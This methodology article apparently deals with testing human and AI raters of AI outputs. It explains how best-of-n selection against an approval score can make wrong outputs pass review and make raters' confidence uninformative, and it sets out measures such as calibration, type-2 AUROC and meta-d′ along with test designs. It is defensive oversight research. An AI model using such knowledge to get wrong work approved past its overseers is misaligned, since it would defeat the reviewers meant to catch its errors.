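On natural items, accuracy rises with stated confidence, but too slowly, so high confidence is informative but overstated. On optimized items, accuracy barely changes with confidence. An overseer could correct for the overstatement on natural items by reading "100%" as 81% and "75%" as 67%. If he applied the same correction to optimized items, he would expect 81% of the verdicts given with 100% confidence to be right, when only 58% are.

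The expected calibration error, which Steyvers and Peters describe as common in computer science, summarizes the curve as the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, with each confidence level weighted by its number of verdicts. Here it rises from 13 to 28 percentage points. It doesn't show whether the rater is overconfident or underconfident, so it should accompany the curve.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a rater who always reports 50% scores 0.25. The invented rater scores 0.212 on natural items and 0.340 on optimized ones, where she would have scored better by always reporting 50%.

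The score can rise for several reasons, and Fleming and Lau give a standard way to separate them:

Brier score = O + C − R

O is a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy, and it is largest when accuracy is 50%. C is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. R, the resolution, is the average squared gap between accuracy at each level and overall accuracy.

| Part | Natural items | Optimized items |
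|---|---|---|
| O (outcomes) | 0.199 | 0.244 |
| C (calibration) | 0.019 | 0.096 |
| R (resolution) | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Brier score | 0.212 | 0.340 |

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. Most of the rise in the score comes from worse calibration, and much of the rest from lower accuracy. R falls almost to zero, but this adds only 0.006 to the score. The Brier score alone is therefore a poor test of metacognitive sensitivity, because confidence can stop distinguishing right judgments from wrong ones while barely changing the score.

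### Setting aside the unsure verdicts

Testers can also leave out the 25 verdicts at 50% in each set and compute accuracy on the remaining 175. This gives 130/175 = 74.3% for natural items and 100/175 = 57.1% for optimized ones. Discarding the unsure verdicts raises accuracy by nearly two points on natural items and lowers it slightly on optimized items.

The rater is "right" on 60% of her unsure verdicts only because the scoring rule treats them as rejections and 15 of the 25 outputs happen to be wrong. Without the unsure verdicts, the type-2 AUROC is 0.59 on natural items and 0.51 on optimized ones, so the rule has little effect on the comparison here. If leaving them out changes a result, testers should report both results. They should also report the share of verdicts they kept, because a rater can look accurate by being unsure about nearly everything.

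### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Metacognitive sensitivity tends to fall when discrimination falls, and meta-d′ is meant to account for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the rater's pattern of confidence. An ideal observer bases her confidence on the same impression as her verdict, without losing any information, so her confidence grows with the distance between that impression and her criterion.

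Maniscalco and Lau introduced the measure in 2012, and Fleming (2017) explains in *HMeta-d* how software fits it. The input is a count of each combination of output, verdict and confidence. Acceptances and rejections must have the same number of confidence levels, but a five-point scale gives rejections one more because the midpoint counts as a rejection. In the invented data, the simplest fix is to merge the 25% and 50% ratings.

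| Outputs | Certain rejection | Less certain rejection | Less certain acceptance | Certain acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (both sets) | 8 | 22 | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong natural | 30 | 45 | 17 | 8 |
| Wrong optimized | 12 | 33 | 25 | 30 |

The software tries out a value m for meta-d′. It places the center of the correct outputs at +m/2 and the center of the wrong ones at −m/2. It also sets a cutoff a for acceptance and a higher cutoff b for certain acceptance. If an accepted output comes from a distribution centered at μ, the model gives this probability that the acceptance is certain:

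(1 − Φ(b − μ)) / (1 − Φ(a − μ))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A mirror-image formula covers rejections. The software multiplies the probabilities of all the confidence levels the rater used, then searches for the m and the confidence cutoffs that maximize the product. During the search, it keeps a/m equal to the rater's c/d′ and the cutoffs in the right order.

The value of meta-d′ thus depends on how confidence divides within acceptances and within rejections. On natural items, the rater is certain about 40 of the 70 correct outputs she accepts (57%), but only 8 of the 25 wrong ones (32%). On optimized items, the shares are 57% and 55%. For rejections, the gap in the share of certain verdicts between right and wrong rejections shrinks from 13 points to zero. Wider gaps require a larger meta-d′, so meta-d′ will be much smaller on the optimized items. No simple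 formula gives its exact value, so it has to be estimated with fitting software.

The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. A value of 1 means the rater's confidence reflects all the information behind her verdicts, and a value of 0.7 means it reflects 70%. The ratio can exceed 1 if she learns something between giving her verdict and stating her confidence.

Servajean and Servajean argue for using meta-d′ wherever the task allows it. In their tests of three AI models on three tasks, type-2 AUROC closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9 across the nine combinations. Mistral-Medium-2508 on a task about spoken and written language had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on a sentiment task, but a lower type-2 AUROC. A tester with only the AUROC would have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was better at judging its own answers. But an overseer who has to use one model on one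 task may reasonably prefer the higher AUROC, since it reflects how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, whatever the reason.

### How much of the fall comes from d′ alone

Testers can estimate how far the type-2 AUROC would fall solely because the wrong outputs became harder to spot. Rahnev's *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* compares observed scores with the scores that signal detection theory predicts from the rater's d′ and criterion. A similar comparison for the invented data uses the cutoffs implied by her ratings of correct outputs. It assumes that the impressions of wrong outputs center lower than those of correct outputs, by 1.20 standard deviations on the natural items and 0.40 on the optimized ones. An ideal observer with those cutoffs would score just over 0.65 on the natural items and 0.54 on the optimized ones.

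That is a fall of about 0.11, the same as the rater's fall from 0.61 to 0.50. She does slightly worse than the ideal observer in both sets, by about the same amount. Harder items could produce the whole fall, so the data give little reason to think that the rater has become worse at judging her own evidence, though the overseer has still lost a useful signal.

Comparing observed with predicted scores only roughly corrects for task difficulty. Rahnev tested 17 measures on large sets of human judgments about images and other simple stimuli. The type-2 AUROC rose strongly as tasks became easier, with an average effect of 2.29 standard deviations between the hardest and easiest conditions. Subtracting the predicted score or dividing by it overcorrected, so that easier tasks gave lower results (−0.49 and −0.39, respectively). The M-ratio varied less with difficulty (−0.18). A small gap between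 observed and predicted scores could therefore come from the correction itself.

Average confidence can also affect the type-2 AUROC, although in theory the measure doesn't depend on whether a rater prefers the top or the bottom of the scale. When Rahnev recoded real ratings to make them higher or lower overall, the higher ratings gave an AUROC about half a standard deviation higher. So if optimized outputs make raters more confident overall, this effect may hide some of the loss in sensitivity.

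### Why the M-ratio fails under strong pressure

The M-ratio divides meta-d′ by d′, so it becomes unstable when optimization succeeds and d′ approaches zero. If the 200 optimized verdicts are treated as independent, a 95% interval for d′ runs from about 0.04 to 0.76. The same meta-d′ gives a ratio 19 times as large at the lower bound as at the upper one. Rahnev recommends tasks with d′ above 1, or accuracy above roughly 69%. The invented rater meets that standard on natural items but falls well short on optimized ones.

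Extreme M-ratios occur even when each person completes many trials. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, examined a large collection of confidence studies. Among people with at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, 4% had a negative M-ratio and 10% had one above 1.5.

M-ratio can also be biased when d′ is low, and more data won't remove this bias. Guggenmos simulated raters who added a fixed amount of noise when they reported their confidence. For moderate amounts of noise, their M-ratio dropped toward zero as d′ approached zero, although their metacognition had not changed. A study of increasing optimization pressure would produce the same downward curve, and a tester could easily conclude that pressure damages metacognition.

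The M-ratio (meta-d′/d′) has no sensible interpretation when d′ is negative. Heavy selection can make d′ negative, because the wrong outputs that survive it may look better than typical correct ones. For example, a rater who accepts 70% of correct outputs and 80% of wrong ones has a d′ of about −0.32. If her confidence is still informative, meta-d′ is positive and the M-ratio is negative. If she is also more confident when she is wrong, both measures are negative, and the ratio is positive and can look like that of a competent rater. Fitting meta-d′ is also difficult when d′ is near zero, because the fit relies on c/d′, which grows without limit as d′ approaches zero.

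Two common fixes for the M-ratio don't help. Fleming and Lau suggest taking its logarithm to reduce extreme values, but the logarithm is undefined when the ratio is zero or negative. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ avoids division, but in Rahnev's comparison the difference fell clearly as tasks became easier. The difference would therefore tend to rise as optimization made items harder, which could hide a real loss in metacognition.

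Fleming's hierarchical model is a better fix for small samples. It estimates all raters together, assuming their M-ratios come from a common distribution, so raters with little data don't get extreme estimates. In Fleming's simulations, the standard fits often found a false difference from the true ratio when raters had fewer than about 200 trials each, while the hierarchical model controlled such errors down to about 50. But the model estimates the logarithm of the M-ratio, so every estimated ratio is positive. The estimate can approach zero for a rater whose confidence is uninformative, but it cannot represent a rater whose confidence is negatively related to her accuracy while d′ is positive, which is one of the outcomes a test on optimized items has to be able to detect.

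The model behind meta-d′ may also fit optimized items badly, because it assumes that the impressions of correct and wrong outputs have the same spread. If optimization makes some wrong outputs very convincing and leaves others obviously bad, the impressions of wrong outputs will spread out. Rahnev also warns that mixing items of different difficulty inflates the estimates, and a test with hundreds of different questions always mixes them. If difficulty varies more in one condition, the M-ratios may differ for that reason alone.

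### Raters with few or no errors

The type-2 AUROC compares a rater's confidence on right verdicts with their confidence on wrong ones, so it is undefined for a rater who makes no mistakes and very unstable for one who makes only a few. With four errors, a change of confidence on one of them can move the score by up to 0.25. Testers shouldn't enter 0.5 or 1 for a rater without errors, since the data can't show whether that rater is less confident when wrong.

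Leaving such raters out can instead make the natural and optimized averages describe different people. A strong rater may make no errors on natural items, and so have no score there, but make ten errors on optimized ones. If testers average all available scores, she counts only toward the optimized average. Rahnev excluded participants with accuracy below 60% or above 95% because their scores can be unstable. Under that rule, the invented rater would stay in the natural set but drop out of the optimized one, where her accuracy is 57.5%. A rule that suits a psychology experiment can therefore remove the failures that a test of optimized outputs is meant to detect.

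Pooling all raters' verdicts avoids undefined scores but mixes differences between raters with differences within them. Suppose Anna is always 100% sure and gets 60 of 100 verdicts right, while Ben is always 75% sure and gets 90 of 100 right. Neither rater's confidence distinguishes their right verdicts from their wrong ones, so each scores 0.5. The pooled score is 0.30 because the more confident rater is less accurate.

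A good compromise is to compare pairs of right and wrong verdicts only within the same rater, then add up the results across raters. A rater with no errors contributes no pairs, and raters with many errors get more weight than those with few, so testers should also check that the result doesn't depend on one or two people. If overseers apply a single confidence threshold to all raters, the pooled score is worth reporting too, because differences between raters will affect which verdicts get a second check.

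### How many verdicts a test needs

With 200 verdicts in each set, the invented test is too small for its main question. If all the verdicts were independent, standard large-sample formulas would give these 95% intervals:

| Measure | Natural | Optimized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 17% to 33% | 45% to 65% | rise of 17 to 43 points |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.53 to 0.69 | 0.42 to 0.57 | fall of about 0 to 0.22 |

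The test shows clearly that the rater accepts more wrong outputs on optimized items, but not whether her metacognitive sensitivity fell, because the interval for the difference just reaches zero. Looked at separately, the interval for natural items excludes 0.5 and the one for optimized items includes it. That isn't evidence of a difference between the two sets, so it doesn't justify reporting that confidence was informative on natural items and uninformative on optimized ones.

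To estimate the fall to within 0.05, the test would need about 950 independent verdicts in each set. The number of errors matters as much as the total, so a natural set with 950 verdicts but only 20 errors would still give a poor estimate.

Comparing individual raters requires more verdicts. Rahnev split each participant's verdicts in half and correlated the results from the two halves. Averaged across the 17 measures, the correlation was 0.42 with 50 trials, 0.86 with 100 and 0.95 with 200. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per participant for comparing conditions and ideally 400 for comparing people. Even with 400, the M-ratio's reliability from one day to the next was only 0.42. These figures come from simple perceptual tasks, on which a person can give hundreds of verdicts in an hour. At ten minutes per program, 100 verdicts take more than 16 hours, so a test of code reviewers will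 usually support conclusions only about the group.

An AI judge can rate thousands of items cheaply, so even trivial differences become statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 trials per estimate and decided that differences in type-2 AUROC of less than 0.05 were too small to matter in practice. They called a difference negligible only if the whole interval lay within that range. Testers should fix such a margin in advance, because finding no significant change is a weak result if the interval also includes a large change.

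### Clustering by rater and question

Verdicts are rarely independent, because one rater may be careless throughout and one output may fool nearly everyone. Suppose 20 raters give 50 verdicts each, and the correlation between the accuracy of two verdicts by the same rater is 0.05. The variance of average accuracy is then 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as large as it would be for independent verdicts, so the 1,000 verdicts estimate average accuracy about as precisely as 290 independent ones would.

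Questions cause the same problem. If ten raters judge the same 100 wrong outputs, testers have 1,000 verdicts but only 100 outputs. A few unusually persuasive outputs could account for most of the confident errors, and a new sample might contain none of them. Adding raters doesn't help with this, so a larger budget is often better spent on more questions.

A paired bootstrap deals with both kinds of clustering. It imitates repeating the study with new raters and new questions:

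1. Draw raters at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original study. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw questions in the same way. If a rater appears twice and a question three times, that rater's verdict on that question counts six times.
3. Compute every measure on the natural items and on the optimized ones, weighting correct and wrong outputs equally, and record the differences.
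4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is the interval.

The procedure is paired because each drawn rater or question includes all its verdicts from both conditions. If a rater is careless or a question is hard in both conditions, the effect partly cancels out of the difference. Drawing the two conditions separately would lose that advantage. Drawing individual verdicts would ignore the clustering and usually make the interval too narrow.

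The method needs a reasonable number of raters, because resampling five people is a poor guide to how a different five would perform. With only a handful of AI judges, it is better to resample only the questions, report each judge separately, and limit the conclusions to those judges. If some resamples contain no errors in one condition, their type-2 AUROC is undefined, and testers should report how often that happened. If it happened more than a few times, the test has too few errors for this measure.

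Refitting meta-d′ in every resample is slow and can fail when the counts are small. Fleming's hierarchical model gives an interval for the group's M-ratio directly. Testers shouldn't run an ordinary t-test on its estimates for individual raters, because the model pulls those estimates toward one another, so they are no longer independent.

### A minimum set of measures

No single measure covers everything an overseer needs to know, so a test report should include at least the following for both natural and optimized items.

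| Measure | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Hit rate, false positive rate and d′ | The false positive rate shows how often wrong outputs get through. The hit rate reveals whether a rater avoids this by rejecting everything, and d′ combines the two. |
| Type-2 AUROC within raters, for all verdicts and for acceptances alone | It measures whether confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, and it remains readable when d′ is near or below zero. |
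| Error rate above the overseers' confidence threshold, and the share of verdicts above it | These are the mistakes that get no second check, and the amount of work the threshold saves. |
| Calibration curve | It shows whether overseers can take stated confidence at face value, and whether a correction fitted on natural items still works. |
| Number of errors, and a paired interval for every difference | Without them, readers can't tell a real change from a test that was too small. |

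Testers should name one of these as the main result before collecting data. The M-ratio is worth adding if, in every condition, d′ is above 1 and each rater has given at least 100 verdicts. Otherwise, the type-2 AUROC predicted from d′ is a safer guide to how much of a fall could come from harder items alone.

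## What item selection does to confidence and accuracy on its own

The choice of items can stop a rater's confidence from tracking her accuracy, even if she judges exactly as before. Long before anyone rated AI outputs, psychologists disagreed about whether people overrate their knowledge or only seemed to because researchers had been asking them trick questions.

### Trick questions and overconfidence

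In the standard experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and state their confidence from 50% to 100%. Average confidence was usually higher than the share of right answers. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that the choice of questions caused this gap. A quiz writer is likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, and unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome.

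In their theory, a person who doesn't know which of two cities is larger relies on a cue, and her confidence is the rate at which that cue has been right in her experience. One cue is whether a city has a team in Germany's top soccer league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, a city with a team was larger than a city without one in 91% of pairs. Someone who has learned this will say 91%, and she will be right on 91% of such pairs if they are drawn at random. If the experimenter favors pairs where the smaller city has the team, she will still say 91% but will often be wrong.

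To test this, they gave 80 students two sets of questions. The first was 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. For the second, they drew 25 of the 65 large West German cities at random and asked which city was bigger in each of the 300 possible pairs. On the general-knowledge questions, the students' average confidence was 66.7%, but only 52.9% of their answers were right. On the random city pairs, average confidence was 70.8% and 71.7% of the answers were right. Answers given with complete certainty were right 72.4% of the time on the first set and 90.8% on the second. When the researchers picked out 50 city pairs that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions, the overconfidence came back, so the subject matter did not explain the difference.

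Warning half of the students about overconfidence made no detectable difference, and a prize for the best performance slightly raised confidence without improving accuracy. The students were much better at judging a whole batch. When they estimated after each 50 questions how many they had got right, they guessed only about one too few on average for the general-knowledge set, but about nine too few for the random city pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that people judge a batch by how they have done on similar tests, which are usually hard. An overseer could ask raters the same question, but raters who are new to optimized outputs lack that experience.

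Juslin reported a similar result in 1994. People in that study answered 62.8% of informally chosen questions correctly and 76.2% of representative ones, according to Koriat's *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (2018). But these early results had a weakness that Griffin and Tversky pointed out in 1992. The representative questions were easier, and overconfidence tends to be greater on hard questions however they are chosen. When they asked people about US states, they found overconfidence on topics where people were right between 49% and 68% of the time.

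Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) reviewed 95 selected sets of questions and 35 representative ones in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds, but accuracy was 64% on the selected sets and 72% on the representative ones. Overconfidence was therefore 9 points on the selected sets and 1 point on the representative ones. When they compared only hard sets with matching accuracy, about 65% on average, overconfidence was 10 points on the selected sets and 5 on the representative ones.

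Selection therefore mattered even at equal difficulty, but half of the overconfidence remained without selection. Juslin and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to how researchers calculate overconfidence. On a scale that starts at 50%, for example, a person who is right half the time can't appear underconfident, so any noise in her ratings looks like overconfidence. After two corrections for such effects, they predicted overconfidence of only 3 points on representative questions that people get right half the time. They advise caution about this figure because each correction rests on its own assumptions.

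### Confidence follows the popular answer

Selection can harm metacognitive sensitivity as well as calibration, and can make people more confident when they are wrong. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) gave 41 students 105 two-choice questions, deliberately including many that mislead people. He then sorted the questions by whether at least 28 students had agreed on an answer, and whether that answer was right.

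He measured sensitivity with the gamma correlation. For each student, gamma pairs every right answer with every wrong one and drops the pairs with equal confidence. It is the share of the remaining pairs in which the student was more confident in the right answer, minus the share in which the student was more confident in the wrong one.

| Questions | Number | Average gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Most students right | 35 | 0.47 |
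| No clear majority | 57 | 0.04 |
| Most students wrong | 13 | −0.24 |
| All | 105 | 0.24 |

A gamma of −0.24 means that the right answer had the higher confidence in only 38% of the untied pairs. On the 13 misleading questions, average confidence was 69.2% but only 22.9% of answers were right, and 29 of 39 students were more confident when wrong. The reversal was just as clear among the more knowledgeable half of the students. Koriat calls this the consensuality principle: confidence follows an answer's popularity rather than its correctness. Popular answers are usually correct because most people are right about most things.

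The students' own answers determined which questions counted as misleading, which could make the result circular. But the reversal also appeared in five experiments from other laboratories, where the researchers had decided in advance which items should mislead people. These are among the 16 experiments in Koriat's 2018 article, all of which showed the reversal, on tasks that included comparing line lengths, remembering sentences and predicting other people's preferences. In two experiments on memory for words, people were right on 56% to 57% of the misleading items and were still more confident when wrong, so the reversal doesn't strictly require most answers to be wrong.

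Koriat's explanation, in *The self-consistency model of subjective confidence* (2012), is that a person brings several considerations to mind and is confident to the extent that those considerations agree. People draw on much the same considerations, so an answer that feels clear to one person tends to be the one most people choose. The students also chose popular answers faster, right or wrong, and were more confident in their faster answers. Koriat (2024), in *Subjective Confidence as a Monitor of the Replicability of the Response*, describes confidence as tracking how reliably a person would make the same choice again. If an AI judge's confidence is the share of its repeated runs that agree, it also measures how reliably the judge makes the same choice.

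Selecting outputs for approval tends to collect wrong outputs that most raters would accept, much like the 13 misleading questions. The principle predicts that raters will be more confident when they accept these outputs than when they correctly reject them. It is uncertain how far this applies to checking AI outputs, because Koriat's students answered from memory and could not run a test or search a passage. The reversal was also fairly weak. When he matched misleading and ordinary questions on how strongly people agreed, people were 15.8 points more confident in the popular answer than in the less popular one on ordinary questions, but only 4.8 points more confident on misleading ones.

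### A model with an unchanged rater

A signal detection calculation shows how quickly selection can produce such a failure. Suppose the rater's impressions have a mean of 0 for wrong outputs and 1.2 for correct ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. She accepts an output when her impression exceeds a criterion of 0.6, halfway between the two means, and her confidence grows with distance from that criterion. Without selection, she accepts 73% of correct outputs and 27% of wrong ones.

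Now someone samples n wrong outputs for each question and shows her only the one she finds most convincing. She accepts it if at least one of the n would have passed on its own, which happens with probability 1 − 0.726ⁿ. The correct outputs do not change.

| n | Wrong outputs accepted | Average impression of a wrong output | d′ from her verdicts | Type-2 AUROC, acceptances only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
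| 1 | 27% | 0 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 72% | 1.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 99% | 1.77 | −1.92 | 0.43 |

With only four samples, she accepts wrong outputs about as often as correct ones. Her confidence still helps a little in telling correct acceptances from wrong ones, because her best impressions come mostly from correct outputs. With sixteen samples, the average wrong output looks better to her than the average correct one (1.77 against 1.2), and she tends to be more confident when accepting wrong outputs than correct ones. Her criterion, her ability to judge quality and the way she turns impressions into confidence are the same in all three rows.

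The d′ of −1.92 overstates the gap between correct and wrong outputs, whose averages differ by only 0.57. The usual formula assumes equal spread, but outputs selected as the best of sixteen vary much less than ordinary ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.54, so almost all of them exceed her criterion. If she raised the criterion to 2, she would still accept more of the wrong outputs (31%) than of the correct ones (21%).

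The model's least realistic assumption is that the selector's impressions of outputs match the rater's exactly. If their impressions of wrong outputs correlated at only 0.5, the rater's impression of the best of sixteen would average 0.88 instead of 1.77. She would then accept about 62% of these outputs, still more than twice the rate without selection. How closely the selector's impressions match the rater's therefore matters as much as n in best-of-n selection.

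### Selecting from wrong outputs, from each kind, or from everything

The table above comes from selecting among wrong outputs only. Testers can also select the best correct output and the best wrong output for each question separately, or ignore the gold labels and select the best output overall. With n = 16, the same rater gives very different results under these three methods.

| Selection | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Type-2 AUROC, acceptances only |
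|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 27% | 0.69 |
| Among wrong outputs only | 73% | 99% | 0.43 |
| Among correct and wrong separately | over 99% | 99% | 0.94 |
| Among all together, half of them correct | over 99% | over 99% | 0.68 |

Selecting only among wrong outputs measures how often a thorough search can get a wrong output past the rater. It suits cases where a policy, or a person using one, gains from passing off wrong work. It also suits questions that the policy can't answer, where every sample is wrong and the selector can only choose the most convincing one. But because only the wrong outputs are polished, an alert rater could learn during the test that the most polished outputs are usually wrong, a rule that would fail outside the test.

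Selecting separately removes that clue. It tests whether the rater can still tell correct outputs from wrong ones when both are chosen to look as convincing as possible. In the model, both averages rise by 1.77, so the gap between them stays at 1.2, but her criterion does not move and she accepts nearly everything. A tester who looked only at her verdicts would conclude she had almost lost the ability to tell the outputs apart. With 100 outputs of each kind, she might accept all of the correct ones and 99 of the wrong ones, for a d′ of about 0.4 after the usual correction for extreme rates.

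Her confidence shows that she can still tell correct outputs from wrong ones. The type-2 AUROC of 0.94 is higher than before selection because the selected outputs of each kind are more alike, so the two groups overlap less. If she raised her criterion to about 2.37, she would accept 87% of the correct outputs and 13% of the wrong ones, which is better than she did on ordinary outputs. The confidence scale may hide much of this ability. If she had only two levels and reported complete certainty for any impression above 1.6, she would be certain about nearly every correct output she accepted and about 60% of the wrong ones, and the AUROC would drop to 0.70. Testers who select this way should therefore give raters a scale with several levels of high confidence.

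Selecting among all outputs together is closest to what a company does when it samples several answers and shows the user the best one. It measures how often the overseer can trust an acceptance in use, and the result depends heavily on how good the policy is. If half of the policy's outputs are correct, about 90% of the selected ones are correct. The rater accepts essentially all of them, so her accuracy rises from 73% to about 90%. If only one output in twenty is correct, selection raises the share of correct outputs to about 22%. But she accepts nearly all of these too, so her accuracy falls from 73% to about 23%.

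A real policy is good at some questions and very bad at others, so selecting among all its outputs will make the rater look better on easy questions and worse on hard ones. An average over all questions can hide the worse results on the hard ones. Testers should report results grouped by how often the policy answers each question correctly without selection. They will also need many questions, because a set of selected outputs that is 90% correct contains few wrong ones for estimating a false positive rate.

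### Is the test rigged?

One objection is that anyone will fail a test made of items chosen to fool them. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a wine taster whose friend sometimes serves him an untypical bottle to test his limits. The taster's mistakes on those bottles are weak evidence of how well he knows wine, and by the same reasoning a rater's mistakes on the best of sixteen wrong outputs don't tell us much about how well she reviews.

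If the test is meant to measure her general skill, the objection is right, and a poor result shouldn't be taken to mean she is a bad rater. But an overseer wants to know whether to rely on her confidence in a particular job. Gigerenzer and colleagues drew their cities at random from the large cities of West Germany because that was the population the students had learned about. For an overseer, the relevant population is the outputs the rater will receive. If the system always shows her the best of sixteen according to a reward model, a random sample of her work consists of selected outputs. A test on natural items would then be unrepresentative and would make her look better than she is on the job. Koriat makes a related point that people seem good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on quizzes and memory tests partly because most people get ordinary questions right.

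Selected items represent the rater's work only if the test copies the selection in use. The test must use the same n, the same selector, and similar questions, and it must select among all outputs without looking at the gold labels. Using n = 64 to test a system that uses n = 4, or selecting only among wrong outputs, gives a worst case instead. A worst case is useful for deciding what to guard against, or for testing a system whose users may try to get bad work approved, but it should not be used to estimate the everyday error rate. It is also the worst case only for that amount of search, since a larger n or a better search method could find items that mislead the rater more. Training can change a policy's outputs in ways that best-of-n selection can't, so a system that trains on approval needs a test on outputs from the trained policy.

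Selection biases a test when testers choose items that raters misjudged and then count those same mistakes as the result. Suppose a rater tosses a coin to decide whether to accept each of 200 wrong outputs. She accepts about 100 of them, and a tester who keeps only those will report that she accepts every wrong output. If she tossed again for the same 100, she would accept about 50. Testers can use raters' verdicts to find convincing outputs, but they then need to collect new verdicts from people who haven't seen those outputs.

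## Best-of-n selection against raters

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to apply optimization pressure because it requires no training. Testers repeat it for several values of n and show the winning outputs to raters who have not seen them before. If the raters' confidence predicts their accuracy less well as n grows, choosing among ordinary outputs is enough to make that confidence less informative.

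### Running the test

1. Choose questions with reliable gold labels. Sample N outputs for each question from one policy, with the same prompt and sampling settings throughout. N must be at least as large as the largest n in the test.
2. Give every output a gold label.
3. Give every output an approval score.
4. For each n, draw n of a question's N outputs at random and keep the one with the highest score. At n = 1 this is just a random output, so it serves as the natural item.
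5. Ask fresh raters for a verdict and a confidence rating on each selected output. Mix the levels of n in random order.
6. Compute each measure separately for each n, and plot it with its interval. A logarithmic scale suits n, because each extra output adds less pressure than the one before.

Suppose a test has 60 questions with 16 outputs each, and uses n = 1, 4 and 16. Rating each output once for selection takes 960 ratings. Collecting three fresh ratings of the selected output for each question at each n takes another 540. The total is 1,500 ratings, or 75 hours at three minutes each. Twenty-five raters could do this in three hours each without seeing any question twice. Sixteen would each rate one output per question for selection, and the other nine would each rate one selected output per question, 20 at each n.

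Different people score the outputs for a question, so the winner may be the output with the most generous rater. Subtracting each rater's average from her scores removes most of this effect. Having one rater score all 16 outputs would avoid it entirely, but she could then work out the answer by comparing them, which a reviewer who sees only one output can't do.

Sixty questions are enough for a pilot but not for a firm result. If half of the selected outputs are wrong, the false positive rate at each level would be estimated from about 30 outputs. If raters agreed completely about each of them, a 95% interval around a rate of 50% would run from about 32% to 68%. The 180 verdicts per level are also fewer than the 200 in the invented data set, which was too small to show whether the fall in type-2 AUROC from 0.61 to 0.50 was real.

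### Who supplies the selecting score

Approval scores can come from the tested raters, from other raters, or from an AI stand-in. Using the tested raters' own scores favors outputs that exploit those raters' weaknesses, so this is usually the hardest test for a given n. But raters can't judge an output afresh after scoring it, so testers can split the group in two and have each half select outputs for the other. The result then covers weaknesses the group shares but misses those peculiar to one person.

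Selecting the best of n outputs by other raters' scores tests whether what convinces one group also convinces another. This suits an overseer whose reviewers check outputs that a supplier has already tuned to its own annotators. If the tested raters' results don't change with n, they are harder to interpret, because these raters may be resisting the selection pressure or may just have different tastes from the group that made the selection.

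An AI stand-in makes a large n practical, and it is closest to how developers select outputs in practice. In the budget above, it would cut the human work for 60 questions to 540 ratings, or 27 hours, and the full 75 hours would cover 166 questions. In an early example, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used a reward model to choose among a language model's answers. People preferred the chosen answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Both comparisons are with answers written by people, so they don't show how much selection increased approval.

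A model that stands in for raters needs a lot of data to be useful as a selector. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained small reward models to imitate a large one that took the place of human raters. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small models barely beat chance. If the rater under test is also a reward model, developers can split their preference data in half and train one model to select and another to judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes such a split.

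### Why the selecting ratings can't serve as the test

Reporting the winners' scores from the 960 selecting ratings, without collecting fresh ones, is the most serious error testers can make with best-of-n, because an output wins partly through luck, like the outputs that the coin-tossing rater accepted in the previous section.

Suppose the scores that two raters give to outputs for the same question correlate at 0.6. If scores follow a normal distribution, the output that the first rater scores highest out of 16 averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on that rater's score. Its expected advantage on the second rater's score is only 0.6 × 1.77, or about 1.06, because the rest was luck in the first rating. At n = 4, the advantage shrinks from 1.03 to 0.62.

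Gao and colleagues derive the same kind of shrinkage for reward models. If a score is the sum of an output's true appeal and independent noise, and both are normal, then the share of the winner's lead that is real is

variance of appeal / (variance of appeal + variance of noise)

With variances of 0.6 and 0.4, this share is 0.6, which is also the correlation between two raters with equal and independent noise. If the raters' scores were uncorrelated, the real advantage would be zero, but the winners' selecting scores would still rise to 1.77 standard deviations at n = 16. Shah and Li (2026) point out in *Holdout Best-of-N* that the top score can rise with n even when all candidates are equally good.

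Reusing the selection ratings as test data distorts confidence even more than approval. Suppose outputs are selected by the rater's own estimate, from 0% to 100%, of the chance that each is correct. With 16 outputs per question, nearly every winner will have a rating of 100%. If they all do, every verdict is an acceptance with the same confidence, so the type-2 AUROC is 0.5. Testers would report that selection had destroyed metacognitive sensitivity, even if fresh ratings separated the correct winners from the wrong ones.

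If every output already has several ratings, testers can use some to select and the rest to evaluate. With three ratings, they choose a winner using the first two and take its result from the third. They rotate the roles so that each rating serves once as the test, and average the three results. Shah and Li prove that this gives an unbiased estimate for winners chosen by two ratings, provided the ratings are independent. No calculation on the three existing ratings can give an unbiased estimate for winners chosen by all three without further assumptions about how the ratings vary, but testers can get one by collecting one fresh rating of each winner.

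In one of their simulations, eight candidates had true means between 0.2 and 0.8, each score had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the winner was selected on a single score. With four scores per candidate, the rotating method had a typical error of 0.24. Reusing the scores that selected the winner gave an error of 0.85, which is more than the whole range of true means.

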